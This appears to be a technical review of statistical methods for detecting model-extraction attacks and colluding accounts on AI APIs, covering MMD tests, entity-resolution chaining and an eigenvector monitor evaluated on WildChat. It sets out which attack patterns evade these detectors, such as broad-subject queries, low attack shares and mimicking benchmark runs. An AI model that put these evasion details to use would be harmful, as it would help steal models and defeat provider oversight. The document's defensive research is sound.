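A provider that can tolerate a few false matches could use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It limits the expected share of declared matches that are false, which is more relevant to an investigator reviewing a list of suspicious pairs. The standard version assumes that the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, so the provider would have to check whether the limit holds when many pairs share a client.

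Neither procedure protects honest clients whose true averages lie within the margin of each other. In the invented population above, 11% of unrelated pairs have a true gap below 0.1 standard deviations. The equivalence test would correctly classify these pairs as similar, and more data would only make that result more likely. To reduce such pairs to one in a million, the provider would need a margin of less than a millionth of a standard deviation, and each client would have to send more than 100 trillion queries.

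Comparing more than one number per client reduces coincidental matches. If a single measurement matches for 11% of unrelated pairs, six independent measurements would all match for about two such pairs in a million. The hundreds of distances in an FDI vector are far from independent, but together they hold more information than their average, and so does the way they vary from query to query.

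## Comparing whole distributions instead of averages

Suppose client A sends four queries with scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6, all moderately far from the victim model's training data. Client B sends two very ordinary queries with a score of 1 and two very strange ones with a score of 9. B might be an attacker who mixes generated images with normal photographs, and A might be an honest customer with a poor camera. Both means are exactly 5, so the $t$ statistic is zero, the p-value is 1, and FDINet's rule classifies the clients as colluding. An equivalence test on the means would eventually classify them the same way if both clients kept sending queries in these proportions.

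### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that can pick up differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out the theory and built statistical tests on it. MMD starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two queries. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

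$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Here $x$ and $y$ can be single scores, FDI vectors with 500 entries or sentence embeddings, because only the distance between them matters. A provider using MMD therefore would not have to reduce each FDI vector to a single number, the step that Yao and colleagues left unexplained.

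If two clients draw from the same source, A's queries should be about as similar to B's queries as they are to one another. The estimator adds the average similarity within each client and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j),$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of queries from A and B. With $\sigma=2$, scores one point apart have a similarity of 0.88, scores three points apart 0.32, and scores eight points apart almost none. For the two clients above, this gives:

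| Comparison | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Within A | 6 | 0.856 |
| Within B | 6 | 0.334 |
| Between A and B | 16 | 0.160 |

The estimate is $0.856+0.334-2\times0.160=0.87$.

The sums leave out the comparison of each query with itself, which would always be 1. This makes the estimator unbiased, so it averages zero when the two sources are the same and sometimes comes out slightly negative. A biased version keeps the self-comparisons and is never negative, but it makes small samples look further apart than they are.

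With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two, by contrast, cannot separate distributions that share a mean and a variance. They also use a Gaussian kernel to compare a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution that has the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails. The MMD between the two is above zero.

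This guarantee assumes unlimited data. Suppose one client draws 50 queries from an enormous pool, and another draws 50 from a list of 2,500 that was itself a random sample of that pool. In about 61% of cases, the second client never repeats a query, and its 50 queries then look exactly like 50 drawn directly from the pool. Gretton and colleagues use a similar construction to show that no two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ.

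### Choosing the bandwidth

The value of 0.87 depends heavily on the bandwidth. With $\sigma=20$, the same eight scores give an estimate of $-0.01$. When the bandwidth is much larger than the distances between queries, MMD² is approximately the squared difference in means divided by $\sigma^2$, so the provider is again comparing averages. With $\sigma=0.1$, only exact repeats count as similar. The estimate is then 0.5, but only because both clients sent some scores twice. Two clients who never repeated a query would get an estimate near zero whatever they sent.

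A common compromise, the median heuristic, sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between queries. Another approach chooses the kernel that best separates two samples. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes* recommends doing this on one part of the data and testing on another, since otherwise the kernel would be fitted to chance differences. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that MMD² values from different kernels are not comparable. A provider that ranks pairs of clients by similarity therefore has to use the same kernel for every pair.

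### Choosing the threshold

A permutation test shows whether 0.87 is large. If A and B have the same source, any four of the eight scores could equally well carry the label A. The provider can compute MMD² for each of the 35 ways to split the eight scores into two groups of four. The actual split gives the largest value, and the next largest is 0.42. The p-value is 1/35, or 0.029, so the test rejects the hypothesis of a common source. With only three scores per client, there would be ten splits, and the p-value could not fall below 0.1.

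Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the tester draws $B$ random relabellings instead. If $r$ of them give an MMD² at least as large as the observed one, *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) computes the p-value as

$$p=\frac{r+1}{B+1}.$$

*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) emphasises that permutation tests keep the false-rejection rate at the chosen level for any sample size, as long as the observations are exchangeable. This means that swapping their labels would make no statistical difference if the null hypothesis were true. A JBA attack breaks this condition because its queries come in families of near-copies, so the provider would have to relabel whole families rather than individual queries.

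The other way to set a threshold is to measure MMD² repeatedly between batches of benign queries and take a high percentile of the results. Unlike a permutation threshold, which allows only for sampling noise, this threshold can also allow for the normal difference between a Monday and a Saturday, but only if the benign batches come from different days.

### Two other tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative distributions. For every possible score, it computes the share of each client's queries at or below that score, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. All of A's queries and half of B's score 6 or below, so the gap is 0.5. With four queries each, a gap of at least 0.5 occurs in 66% of relabellings, so it is not evidence that the clients differ. With 20 queries each in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.01. The test needs no bandwidth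 and can detect any difference between two distributions of single numbers, given enough data. However, it works on only one number per query, and the extensions to vectors that Gretton and colleagues review are more complicated.

A classifier two-sample test handles vectors by training a classifier to tell the clients apart. The provider labels A's queries 0 and B's queries 1, trains on part of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) described this strategy as simple and relatively unexplored. The differences the test can detect depend on the classifier. On A and B's eight scores, a linear classifier has one cut-off and could label at most six correctly, while a small decision tree with two cut-offs could label all eight.

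Classifier two-sample tests lose power on small datasets because some of the data must be set aside for training, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers them unsuitable for such datasets. With 50 queries per client and half held out, the classifier would have to label at least 32 of the 50 held-out queries (64%) correctly for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. With 50,000 queries per client, an accuracy of 50.4% would be enough. Accuracy is easy to interpret, so a provider could set an equivalence margin on it, such as 55%. But a badly trained classifier would then make every pair of clients look alike.

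### Resemblance and unusualness

A provider can use any of these tests to check whether two clients resemble each other, in which case a small distance is suspicious. It can also compare a stream of traffic with past benign traffic to check whether the stream is unusual, in which case a large distance is suspicious.

When a client has sent few queries, a two-sample test may give an unclear result. This raises no alarm if the test compares the client with benign history, but FDINet's rule for comparing two clients flags them as colluding. Replacing the $t$ test with MMD does not change that.

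The two comparisons can also give different results. Two unrelated attackers who use different methods are both unusual but do not resemble each other, while two colluders who send only ordinary prompts may closely resemble each other without being unusual.

Most work on extraction compares clients or streams with benign data. An early example is the VarDetect monitor of Pal and colleagues, which uses MMD to compare a client's recent queries with the victim's training images. It computes the distance on features from a neural network trained to separate those images from noisy copies of them. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged all three types of attack in their main tests and neither of two types of benign user, one of whom sent images from classes the victim had never been trained on. They found this threshold by comparing results at several settings, so the clean separation says little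 about the false-alarm rate on new customers. (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* also describes PRADA as an MMD test, but PRADA tests whether distances are normally distributed.)

### Windows of language-model traffic

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues applied MMD to prompts. Their detector takes a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or many, and embeds each query. It then draws 20 batches of 1,500 queries from past benign traffic and averages the MMD² between the window and each batch. The kernel is an average of four Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths of half, one, two and four times the median heuristic. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between benign batches, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

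The evaluation covered 14 pairings of an attack with normal traffic. The attack queries came from four published methods: questions exploring medical knowledge, reading-comprehension questions wrapped in a template, and two kinds of query built from Wikipedia text. The normal queries came from the victim model's task, such as film reviews for a sentiment classifier. For the medical attack, they were health-related chatbot prompts.

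They also adapted six other methods to the same embeddings, windows and benign calibration data. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of benign traffic, relative to its spread. Pseudo-class energy groups benign queries into clusters and scores new ones by their distance from them. DATE is an anomaly detector for text. CAP comes from a defence that alters a model's answers, but they kept only the part that measures how much of the embedding space the queries cover. The adapted PRADA uses distances between nearest neighbours, and the adapted SEAT uses the share of very similar pairs. The table shows the percentage of benign windows flagged, then the percentage flagged at four shares of attack queries.

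| Method | False alarms | 5% attack | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 |

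At shares of 10% and above, MMD detected more attacks than any other method and raised far fewer false alarms. At 5%, Mahalanobis distance detected more attacks than MMD but flagged one benign window in seven. A fair comparison at that share would require setting both methods to the same false-alarm rate.

Detection rates varied widely around the 59.0% average. At a 5% share, the detector caught every window with template-wrapped questions, but only 4% of windows in which one type of Wikipedia-based attack was mixed with questions from SQuAD or BoolQ, two question-answering datasets. Many of the other pairings are fairly easy to detect because film reviews and encyclopaedia sentences cover different subjects. A general chatbot's ordinary traffic covers far more topics, so an attack would have to be more distinctive to stand out.

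Detection falls off quickly at low shares for a mathematical reason. If a fraction $\rho$ of a window comes from the attack distribution $P_a$ and the rest from the benign distribution $P_b$, the window differs from benign traffic by only $\rho$ times the difference between the two distributions. Squaring gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{window},P_b)=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_a,P_b).$$

At a 5% attack share, the signal is 1/400 of its value for a pure attack. For purely benign traffic, the random error in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the window size, so halving the attack share requires a window about four times as large. Detecting a 1% share as easily as a 5% share in 1,500 queries would take about 37,500 queries. In a separate test on five of the pairings, with a 5% share, Liu and colleagues detected 74% of attacks using windows of 1,500 queries and 1% of attacks using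 windows of 100.

### Where the 0.3% comes from

A threshold at the 95th percentile of benign comparisons should flag about 5% of benign windows, but it flagged only 0.3% because of averaging. The threshold is based on comparisons between single batches, while a new window's score is an average over 20 batches and so varies less. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%. With five, it was 0.3%. Averaging lowered the false-alarm rate without reducing detection at a 5% share, but a provider that chose the 95th percentile would not know in advance what false-alarm rate to expect.

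The 0.3% false-alarm rate is also based on only about six flagged windows out of 2,100 (14 pairings, three random seeds per pairing and 50 benign windows per seed). Some pairings used the same normal dataset and had identical false-alarm figures for every method, which suggests that the same benign windows were counted more than once.

The way the benign windows were drawn probably inflates the result more. For each pairing, Liu and colleagues randomly put 80% of the normal queries into a reference pool and 20% into an evaluation pool, then sampled all the benign windows from the evaluation pool. The distributions of the two pools therefore differ only by chance. The benign comparisons that set the threshold also use random batches from a single pool, so they capture little more than the sampling noise that a permutation test would.

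The windows also overlap. BoolQ has about 16,000 questions. Even using all of them would give an evaluation pool of only about 3,200, and two windows of 1,500 would share about 700 questions on average. Fifty such windows provide much less evidence than fifty separate days of traffic.

In real traffic, one customer's script may send 200 similar prompts in an hour, an exam may bring thousands of students with the same questions, and people's interests change from month to month. Random sampling from one pool spreads these bursts and shifts evenly over the windows. Khilar tested an MMD detector calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate on whole weekly populations of real chat users and measured a rate of 11.6%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that traffic may drift and recommend regular recalibration, which requires keeping attack queries out of the benign reference data.

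### From a flagged window to an account

An alarm applies to the whole window. Suppose 50 accounts have sent 30 queries each and five of them are colluders. The attack share is 10%, which is usually enough to trigger an alarm, but 45 of the 50 accounts are honest. Liu and colleagues had no account data, so their results do not show how a provider would find the five colluders.

Comparing each account separately with benign history avoids diluting the signal, because a colluder's 30 queries are all attack queries. But it also makes honest customers look unusual, because no customer's queries are a random sample of everyone's traffic. A chemistry student asks about chemistry and a programmer about code, so both will differ from the average of all users. A large window works partly because it mixes many people's queries and evens out their interests.

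MMD gives some information about which queries make a window differ from benign history. For any query, the provider can compute its average similarity to the window and subtract its average similarity to benign history. Gretton and colleagues call this difference the witness function. It is high for the kinds of query that are overrepresented in the window, so a provider could rank accounts by its average over their queries. An honest user who asked the same kinds of question would also rank high, and the colluders would rank low if their queries were close to ordinary ones.

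### Using MMD to compare pairs of clients

MMD could replace the $t$ test in FDINet's second stage. The provider would compute MMD² between the FDI vectors, or embeddings, of each pair of suspicious clients and treat a small value as a sign that the two share a source. The provider would need an equivalence test with a margin on the MMD, such as those Liu and Gandy developed for whole distributions, to avoid accusing clients merely because they sent few queries.

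The provider could set this margin the same way as for a difference in means, by measuring distances between its own test accounts and between unrelated customers. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) uses a similar approach to detect when someone else is playing on a video-game account. It summarises a player's matches with 12 numbers. In the comparisons it reports, the largest distance between samples from one account was 3.3, while the smallest between different accounts was 4.5. However, the shorter samples from each account were contained in the longer ones, which would have made the distances within an account too small, so a provider should use separate queries for each sample.

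It should also use the unbiased estimator. Suppose two clients draw their queries from the same source, and the average similarity between separate queries is 0.6. The biased estimator would put the clients about 0.016 apart on average if each had sent 50 queries, and a thousandth of that distance apart if each had sent 50,000. With a single margin for all pairs, small colluding accounts could escape detection just because they had sent few queries.

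An approximation makes the amount of computation manageable. For two clients with 50,000 queries each, the exact calculation requires 2.5 billion similarities between one client's queries and the other's, and 3,000 suspects form about 4.5 million pairs. Random Fourier features replace the kernel with a list of perhaps a thousand numbers for each query. The provider averages these lists once per client, and the distance between two clients' averages approximates the MMD. Permutation tests would add more computation. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers a version that is hundreds of times faster but has less statistical power.

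It is harder to predict whether MMD would identify colluders more accurately. Unrelated clients are less likely to match by coincidence when the provider compares whole distributions, which would reduce the false matches that overwhelm a comparison of means. But colluders also have more ways to differ. If one account sends the mathematics prompts and another the programming prompts, the MMD between their embeddings will be large, and a more sensitive test will make the provider more confident in wrongly clearing them. MMD also would not protect honest customers who send the same kinds of query from being flagged.

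As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of MMD between pairs of clients for detecting extraction. Khilar used MMD only to compare traffic with benign history. A useful first experiment would be to use MMD to compare Knockoff with ActiveThief, two attacks that the $t$ test could not reliably tell apart. If ActiveThief's selection of images changes the spread or shape of the FDI values more than their mean, MMD should be able to separate them.

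## Finding a group of colluders among many ordinary users

A provider that has compared thousands of pairs of clients still has to work out which matches belong to the same campaign. Similarity is not transitive, so the obvious method of grouping A, B and C whenever A matches B and B matches C can put clients together that don't match each other. Suppose the mean FDIs of A, B and C are spaced 0.05 standard deviations apart, in that order. With plenty of data and a margin of 0.06, an equivalence test will match A with B and B with C, but not A with C, because their means are 0.1 standard deviations apart.

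FDINet's rule makes this worse, because an account with few queries matches almost everyone. Two clients who have each sent 50,000 queries may clearly differ from each other, yet the test may find no significant difference between either of them and a new customer who has sent 50. The two clients then end up in the same group because both match the new customer.

### Chains of matches

Researchers who clean databases also face this problem. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) reviews methods for deciding which records describe the same person or thing. Many of these methods first link pairs of records and then need a second step to resolve contradictions among the links. The simplest second step, called transitive closure, groups all records connected by a chain of links. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) uses transitive closure as the baseline for judging all other methods.

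A single wrong link can merge records that don't belong together. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives the example of three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. The program never compared the first record with the third, but both had a link to the second, so a restaurant in Portland and one in Seattle were treated as the same business. On two datasets, transitive closure cut the F1 score from 54% to zero and from 66.7% to 0.2%, because common values linked unrelated records into enormous groups.

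Colluder detection is at least as vulnerable to chaining, in which a series of pairwise matches joins unrelated clients into one group. If the provider compares one average per client, the clients can be ordered by that average, and a chain breaks only where two neighbours differ by more than the margin. Among thousands of suspects there are few such gaps, so nearly everyone would end up in one group. Even if false matches fell at random, the theory of random networks predicts a very large group once clients average more than one false match each. With 100,000 clients, that happens when the false-match rate exceeds one pair in 100,000. At twice that rate, about 80% of clients would be in one group.

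One remedy is to give each group a central member and admit only clients that match it directly. This prevents long chains but produces more, smaller groups. *Entity Resolution in Practice* adds a step that can merge two such groups. The step takes up to three representatives from each group, compares every cross-group pair, and blocks the merge if any comparison fails.

That veto works less well for colluders than for restaurant records. A different city is strong evidence of a different business, but tests often fail to match clients who belong together. If a test misses 5% of colluding pairs and its errors are independent, at least one of nine comparisons will fail 37% of the time. With an equivalence test at 80% power, this rises to 87%.

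A provider can also skip the groups and score each account on all its matches. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, tested several ways of doing this on nine sets of social-media accounts that a platform had attributed to influence operations. They first corrected each similarity for how active the two accounts were. For example, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, because very active accounts share many popular hashtags by chance.

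The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen account from an influence operation ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Multiplying the p-values for all of an account's partners gave the best average AUC, about 0.75, and counting its suspicious partners did nearly as well. A third method used an eigenvector to score accounts by their position in the whole network. Its AUC ranged from 0.98 for one operation to 0.22 for another, so looking at the whole network did not reliably improve the result.

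### A fingerprint for each account

The most detailed work on groups of extraction accounts is an October 2026 preprint by Khilar, an independent researcher. Its monitor measures how similar all the accounts are to one another, then looks for a set that is similar as a group. It never decides whether two particular accounts match. The advantage is that faint signals from many pairs add up to a clear one.

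The monitor begins by turning each account's queries into a list of numbers, called its fingerprint. For account $a$ with $n_a$ queries, each number has the form

$$\rho_a(\omega_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega_j\cdot\varphi(x_i)},$$

where $\varphi(x_i)$ is the embedding of a query, $\omega_j$ is a randomly chosen direction and scale in the space of embeddings, and the upright $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. These are the random Fourier features that can also approximate MMD. Each query contributes an arrow of length one, whose angle depends on the query's meaning. Arrows from similar queries point the same way and add up, while arrows from varied queries largely cancel. Ten identical queries give a total length of 10, and ten unrelated ones typically give about 3.

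Some topics are always popular, so the monitor next compares the fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks:

$$y_a=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\frac{\rho_a-n_a\mu}{\sqrt{n_a}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the numbers that one ordinary query contributes. As a simplified example, suppose each query contributes a single real number, which for ordinary queries averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, 25 ordinary queries would add up to 2.5, but one account's 25 queries add up to 7.5. The excess of 5, divided by $\sqrt{25}\times0.5$, is 2, so the account is two standard deviations above normal. The full calculation does the same for several hundred numbers at once and allows for correlations between them. Using recent weeks as the reference keeps gradual changes in everyone's interests from looking suspicious.

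### A matrix of four clients

The monitor then multiplies the corrected fingerprints of every pair of accounts together. In an invented example with only three numbers per fingerprint, A and B are colluders who mostly send mathematics questions, C is an honest student who asks only about chemistry, and D is an ordinary user. Their fingerprints are

$$A=(3,0,1),\quad B=(3,1,0),\quad C=(0,5,0),\quad D=(0,0,1).$$

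To compare two clients, multiply their numbers position by position and add the results. For A and B this gives $3\times3+0\times1+1\times0=9$. The full matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for A and B stands out among the pairs, but the largest number in the table is C's similarity to itself. This affects the next step, which computes the matrix's leading eigenvector. An eigenvector is a set of weights, one per client, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix. The leading eigenvector is the one that this multiplication scales by the largest factor, called its eigenvalue. It puts most of its weight where the matrix has its largest block of numbers.

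The monitor selects the fewest accounts that together have at least half of the squared weight. Here, the chemistry student's account, C, has 82% by itself, so the monitor would select only C and miss both colluders.

The remedy, which Khilar calls hollowing, is to remove each client's similarity to itself and divide every other entry by the lengths of the two fingerprints. Each entry then depends only on whether two clients deviate from normal traffic in the same direction, and the size of their deviations no longer matters:

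| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leading eigenvector now has weights of 1 for A and B and 0.32 for C and D. Multiplying the matrix by these weights gives $0.9\times1+0.32\times0.32$, or about 1, for A and $0.32\times1$ for C, so the weights stay the same. After squaring, A and B each carry 45% of the weight, so the monitor selects only the two colluders. The full method also subtracts the average fingerprint of all accounts that week before making the matrix. This would distort an example with only four clients, but with hundreds it removes shifts that affect everyone.

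Removing an account's own contribution has also helped detect fake reviews. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) scored reviewers by how distorted an item's ratings were when they took part. A reviewer's own rating is part of that distortion, and leaving it out raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.779 in a test on Amazon reviews with planted manipulation.

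### From a candidate group to an alarm

There is a leading eigenvector even if nobody is colluding, so the monitor always finds a candidate group. To decide whether the group is suspicious, it measures how concentrated the group's combined queries are at two scales. The coarse scale picks up a shared subject, such as mathematics, and the fine scale picks up near-copies of the same prompt. The score is

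$$T=\ln\bar S_{\text{coarse}}-\ln\bar S_{\text{fine}},$$

where $\bar S$ is again the structure factor, about 1 for queries scattered over the usual topics. A group with a coarse value of 30 and a fine value of 1.5 scores 3.0. A class of students who paste the same homework question might have values of 30 and 20, for a score of only 0.4.

Khilar designed the score on the theory that extraction prompts share a subject but rarely repeat, whereas ordinary groups tend to send near-copies. The experiments did not support this theory. When every colluding account's prompts included four rephrasings of each problem, detection fell only from 88% to 80% of weeks. The score is still useful because it compares two measurements of the same group. Changes in traffic and in the number of accounts therefore largely cancel out, so a threshold set in one month still works reasonably well in the next.

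The monitor sets the threshold using past weeks without a known campaign. It runs the same calculation on each week and chooses a threshold that only 1% of the scores exceed. One version uses the last eight weeks and another uses all earlier weeks. Each past week must stay intact to preserve the similarities between honest users. In a simulation with closely coordinated honest users, thresholds based on whole windows of traffic kept false alarms at 0.6%. When Khilar mixed accounts from different windows, the eigenvector test raised false alarms in 31% of cases.

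### Benign coordination

The main obstacle to this kind of monitoring is benign coordination, which is similarity among ordinary users' queries that arises without any extraction. For example, students may share a deadline, or a company may run one script from several accounts. To limit false alarms to 1% of weeks, the threshold has to be higher than the highest score of any honest group in the other weeks. A campaign that scores below the threshold goes undetected, even if it would look suspicious on its own.

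Khilar showed how abruptly detection can fail in a simulation with 100 accounts, 20 of which colluded to copy an image classifier. The monitor caught every campaign when honest users were only weakly coordinated, but it caught none once there was about one tightly coordinated honest group per window. The honest groups had structure factors of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the attacks.

If an honest group sometimes behaves exactly like the colluders, the provider can catch at most a fraction $\alpha/\pi$ of campaigns, as described earlier. With a false-alarm limit of $\alpha = 1\%$ and the honest group present in $\pi = 20\%$ of weeks, that is 5%. Of 1,000 campaign-free weeks, 200 contain the honest group, and the provider may raise 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 fall in those 200 weeks, the test raises an alarm in only 5% of them. It can do no better in weeks with a campaign, because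 the colluders' queries look the same as the honest group's. This assumes that the honest group's queries are unrelated to the rest of that week's traffic.

A small difference between the campaign and honest groups makes detection slow instead of impossible, because the provider can add up evidence over several weeks. The best possible test needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks on average, where $D$ is the average evidence per week, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $D=0.5$, that is about nine weeks, and halving $D$ doubles the wait. This assumes independent weeks and a provider that knows both distributions of scores. The practical version in the study learns from past traffic instead, and a single week can contribute at most 2.24 units of evidence. An alarm requires 4.6 units, so even an obvious campaign takes three weeks to catch this way.

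A provider can measure how coordinated its honest users are. Khilar compared the leading eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix in real weeks with its value after shuffling queries between accounts. The real value was 1.14 times the shuffled value in the first set of test weeks and 2.22 times the shuffled value in the second set, a few months later. A monitor that works well on one period's traffic may therefore do worse on the next.

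### Tests on real chat traffic

The main experiments used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymised network address as one account. Khilar developed the monitor on the first million messages, from April 2023 to April 2024, using the last 24 weeks of that period as test weeks. After settling every detail, Khilar ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in its design.

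WildChat contains no labelled extraction campaigns, so Khilar planted them. In each test, 50 colluders replaced ordinary accounts and split about 1,640 queries a week among them. In the main campaign, the colluders sent prompts from MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems written by a language model. On the 17 untouched weeks, Khilar counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and none on the same traffic without it.

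The table shows the percentage of mathematics campaigns caught in the untouched weeks, followed by the percentage of false alarms. The last column is for a version that scores a group from each of up to 20 eigenvectors and keeps the highest score.

| Traffic | Plain matrix | Hollowed matrix | Up to 20 eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–252 accounts, MiniLM encoder | 86 / 1.8 | 100 / 1.9 | 97 / 1.9 |
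| 64–252 accounts, E5-small-v2 encoder | 86 / 1.3 | 100 / 0.3 | 100 / 0.0 |
| 260–469 accounts, MiniLM encoder | 90 / 1.0 | 100 / 0.5 | 100 / 2.5 |

Because Khilar fixed the design before seeing these weeks, the detection rates of 86–100% are much stronger evidence than the development results. The false-alarm rates are less certain. Khilar tested many windows of traffic per week, and the false alarms behind the MiniLM encoder's 1.8% and 1.9% rates came from only two or three of the 17 weeks. A provider might therefore see no false alarms for a month or more and then several at once.

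Splitting the queries across accounts hid nearly all campaigns from methods that judged each account separately, which caught at most 1% on the development weeks. The plain-matrix version caught 93% in the same comparison, with false alarms in 0.7% of windows. An MMD test on all the traffic caught 60%, but with the 11.6% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier.

Much of this advantage comes from a threshold that works from one week to the next. When Khilar set every method to a 1% false-alarm rate, using thresholds that a provider could not have known in advance, the plain-matrix version caught 80% and MMD caught 58%. A simple measure of how concentrated the whole week's traffic was caught 70%, and over all possible thresholds it ranked campaigns better than the eigenvector method, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.88. Results for the plain-matrix test ranged from 79% to 93% across repeated runs,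 so small differences between methods mean little.

The subject of the campaign mattered just as much. The monitor detected 62% of campaigns that sent generated programming tasks, but only 1% of those that sent Alpaca, a generated dataset covering many subjects, and 1% of those that sent random real prompts. An attacker who wants a broad copy of a chatbot may therefore be much harder to detect, even without trying to hide, than one who wants its skill in mathematics.

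When the plain-matrix version raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders. But it flagged only 12–31% of the colluders, or about 6 to 15 accounts in a campaign of 50, because its selection rule takes as few accounts as possible. The hollowed version flagged about half of the colluders in the untouched weeks. A provider that suspended only the flagged accounts would leave about half or more of the campaign running.

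The high precision is also partly due to the large share of colluders in the test. They made up 14–50% of the accounts in each window, so flagging accounts at random would have given precision in the same range.

### Larger populations

Khilar tested the effect of making colluders rarer by keeping the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 queries while adding ordinary accounts from different weeks of the year. The table shows the percentage of campaigns caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last column shows how often the actual group of colluders would have scored above the threshold if the monitor had selected exactly those accounts.

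| Accounts | Colluders | Plain matrix | Hollowed matrix | Up to 20 eigenvectors | Actual colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15 | 0 | 93 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0 | 3 | 100 | 100 |

The monitor selected other accounts because groups of ordinary users dominated the leading eigenvector, and the colluders appeared in a later one. The last column shows that the colluders still formed a distinctive group at every size, so the campaign had not become too faint. Random noise was not the cause either, because with 10,000 accounts the average similarity between two colluders in the hollowed matrix was 0.61, and noise would have hidden them only below about 0.08.

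Scoring up to 20 eigenvectors appears to solve the problem, but only when the thresholds are set on the same campaign-free traffic used for the test. A real provider has to set its thresholds beforehand. When Khilar did this with 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, the best version had a false alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%, and its detection rate varied between 53% and 100%. Real populations may be harder still, because drawing accounts from different weeks breaks up the groups of honest users who follow the same news or share the same deadline.

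In separate tests where colluders made up 0.4–2.5% of accounts, Khilar found no detector that was both calibrated and powerful. Splitting the accounts into smaller windows did not help. When each window contained only one colluder, there was no group to find, and every detector failed in all 352 tests. These results cover at most about 10,000 accounts, and a large provider has many more.

### Alarms on benchmark runs

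Companies often send a model a standard set of questions before deciding whether to buy it. Khilar simulated customers doing this from 3 or 10 accounts with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These innocent runs triggered the plain-matrix version in 79–80% of the development weeks, about as often as a real campaign did. On the untouched weeks, the hollowed version flagged every 10-account run and 34% of the 3-account runs. Runs of MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects, triggered the plain-matrix version only 2–7% of the time.

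The monitor therefore detects a group of accounts with an unusual shared subject, whatever their reason for asking about it. This could be a bigger problem for a commercial API than for WildChat, which is a record of people chatting. If benchmark runs are common among an API's customers, they will also appear in the past weeks used to set the threshold. The threshold will then rise until most of these runs no longer trigger an alarm, and mathematics campaigns that look like them will also go undetected.

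### Starting from known colluders

The task is much easier if the provider already knows some of the colluders, perhaps from payment records, because it no longer has to work out which of many similar groups is the campaign. Khilar gave the monitor 15 of the 50 colluders (30%) and added the 50 accounts most similar to them in the hollowed matrix. This recovered 96–100% of all the colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts.

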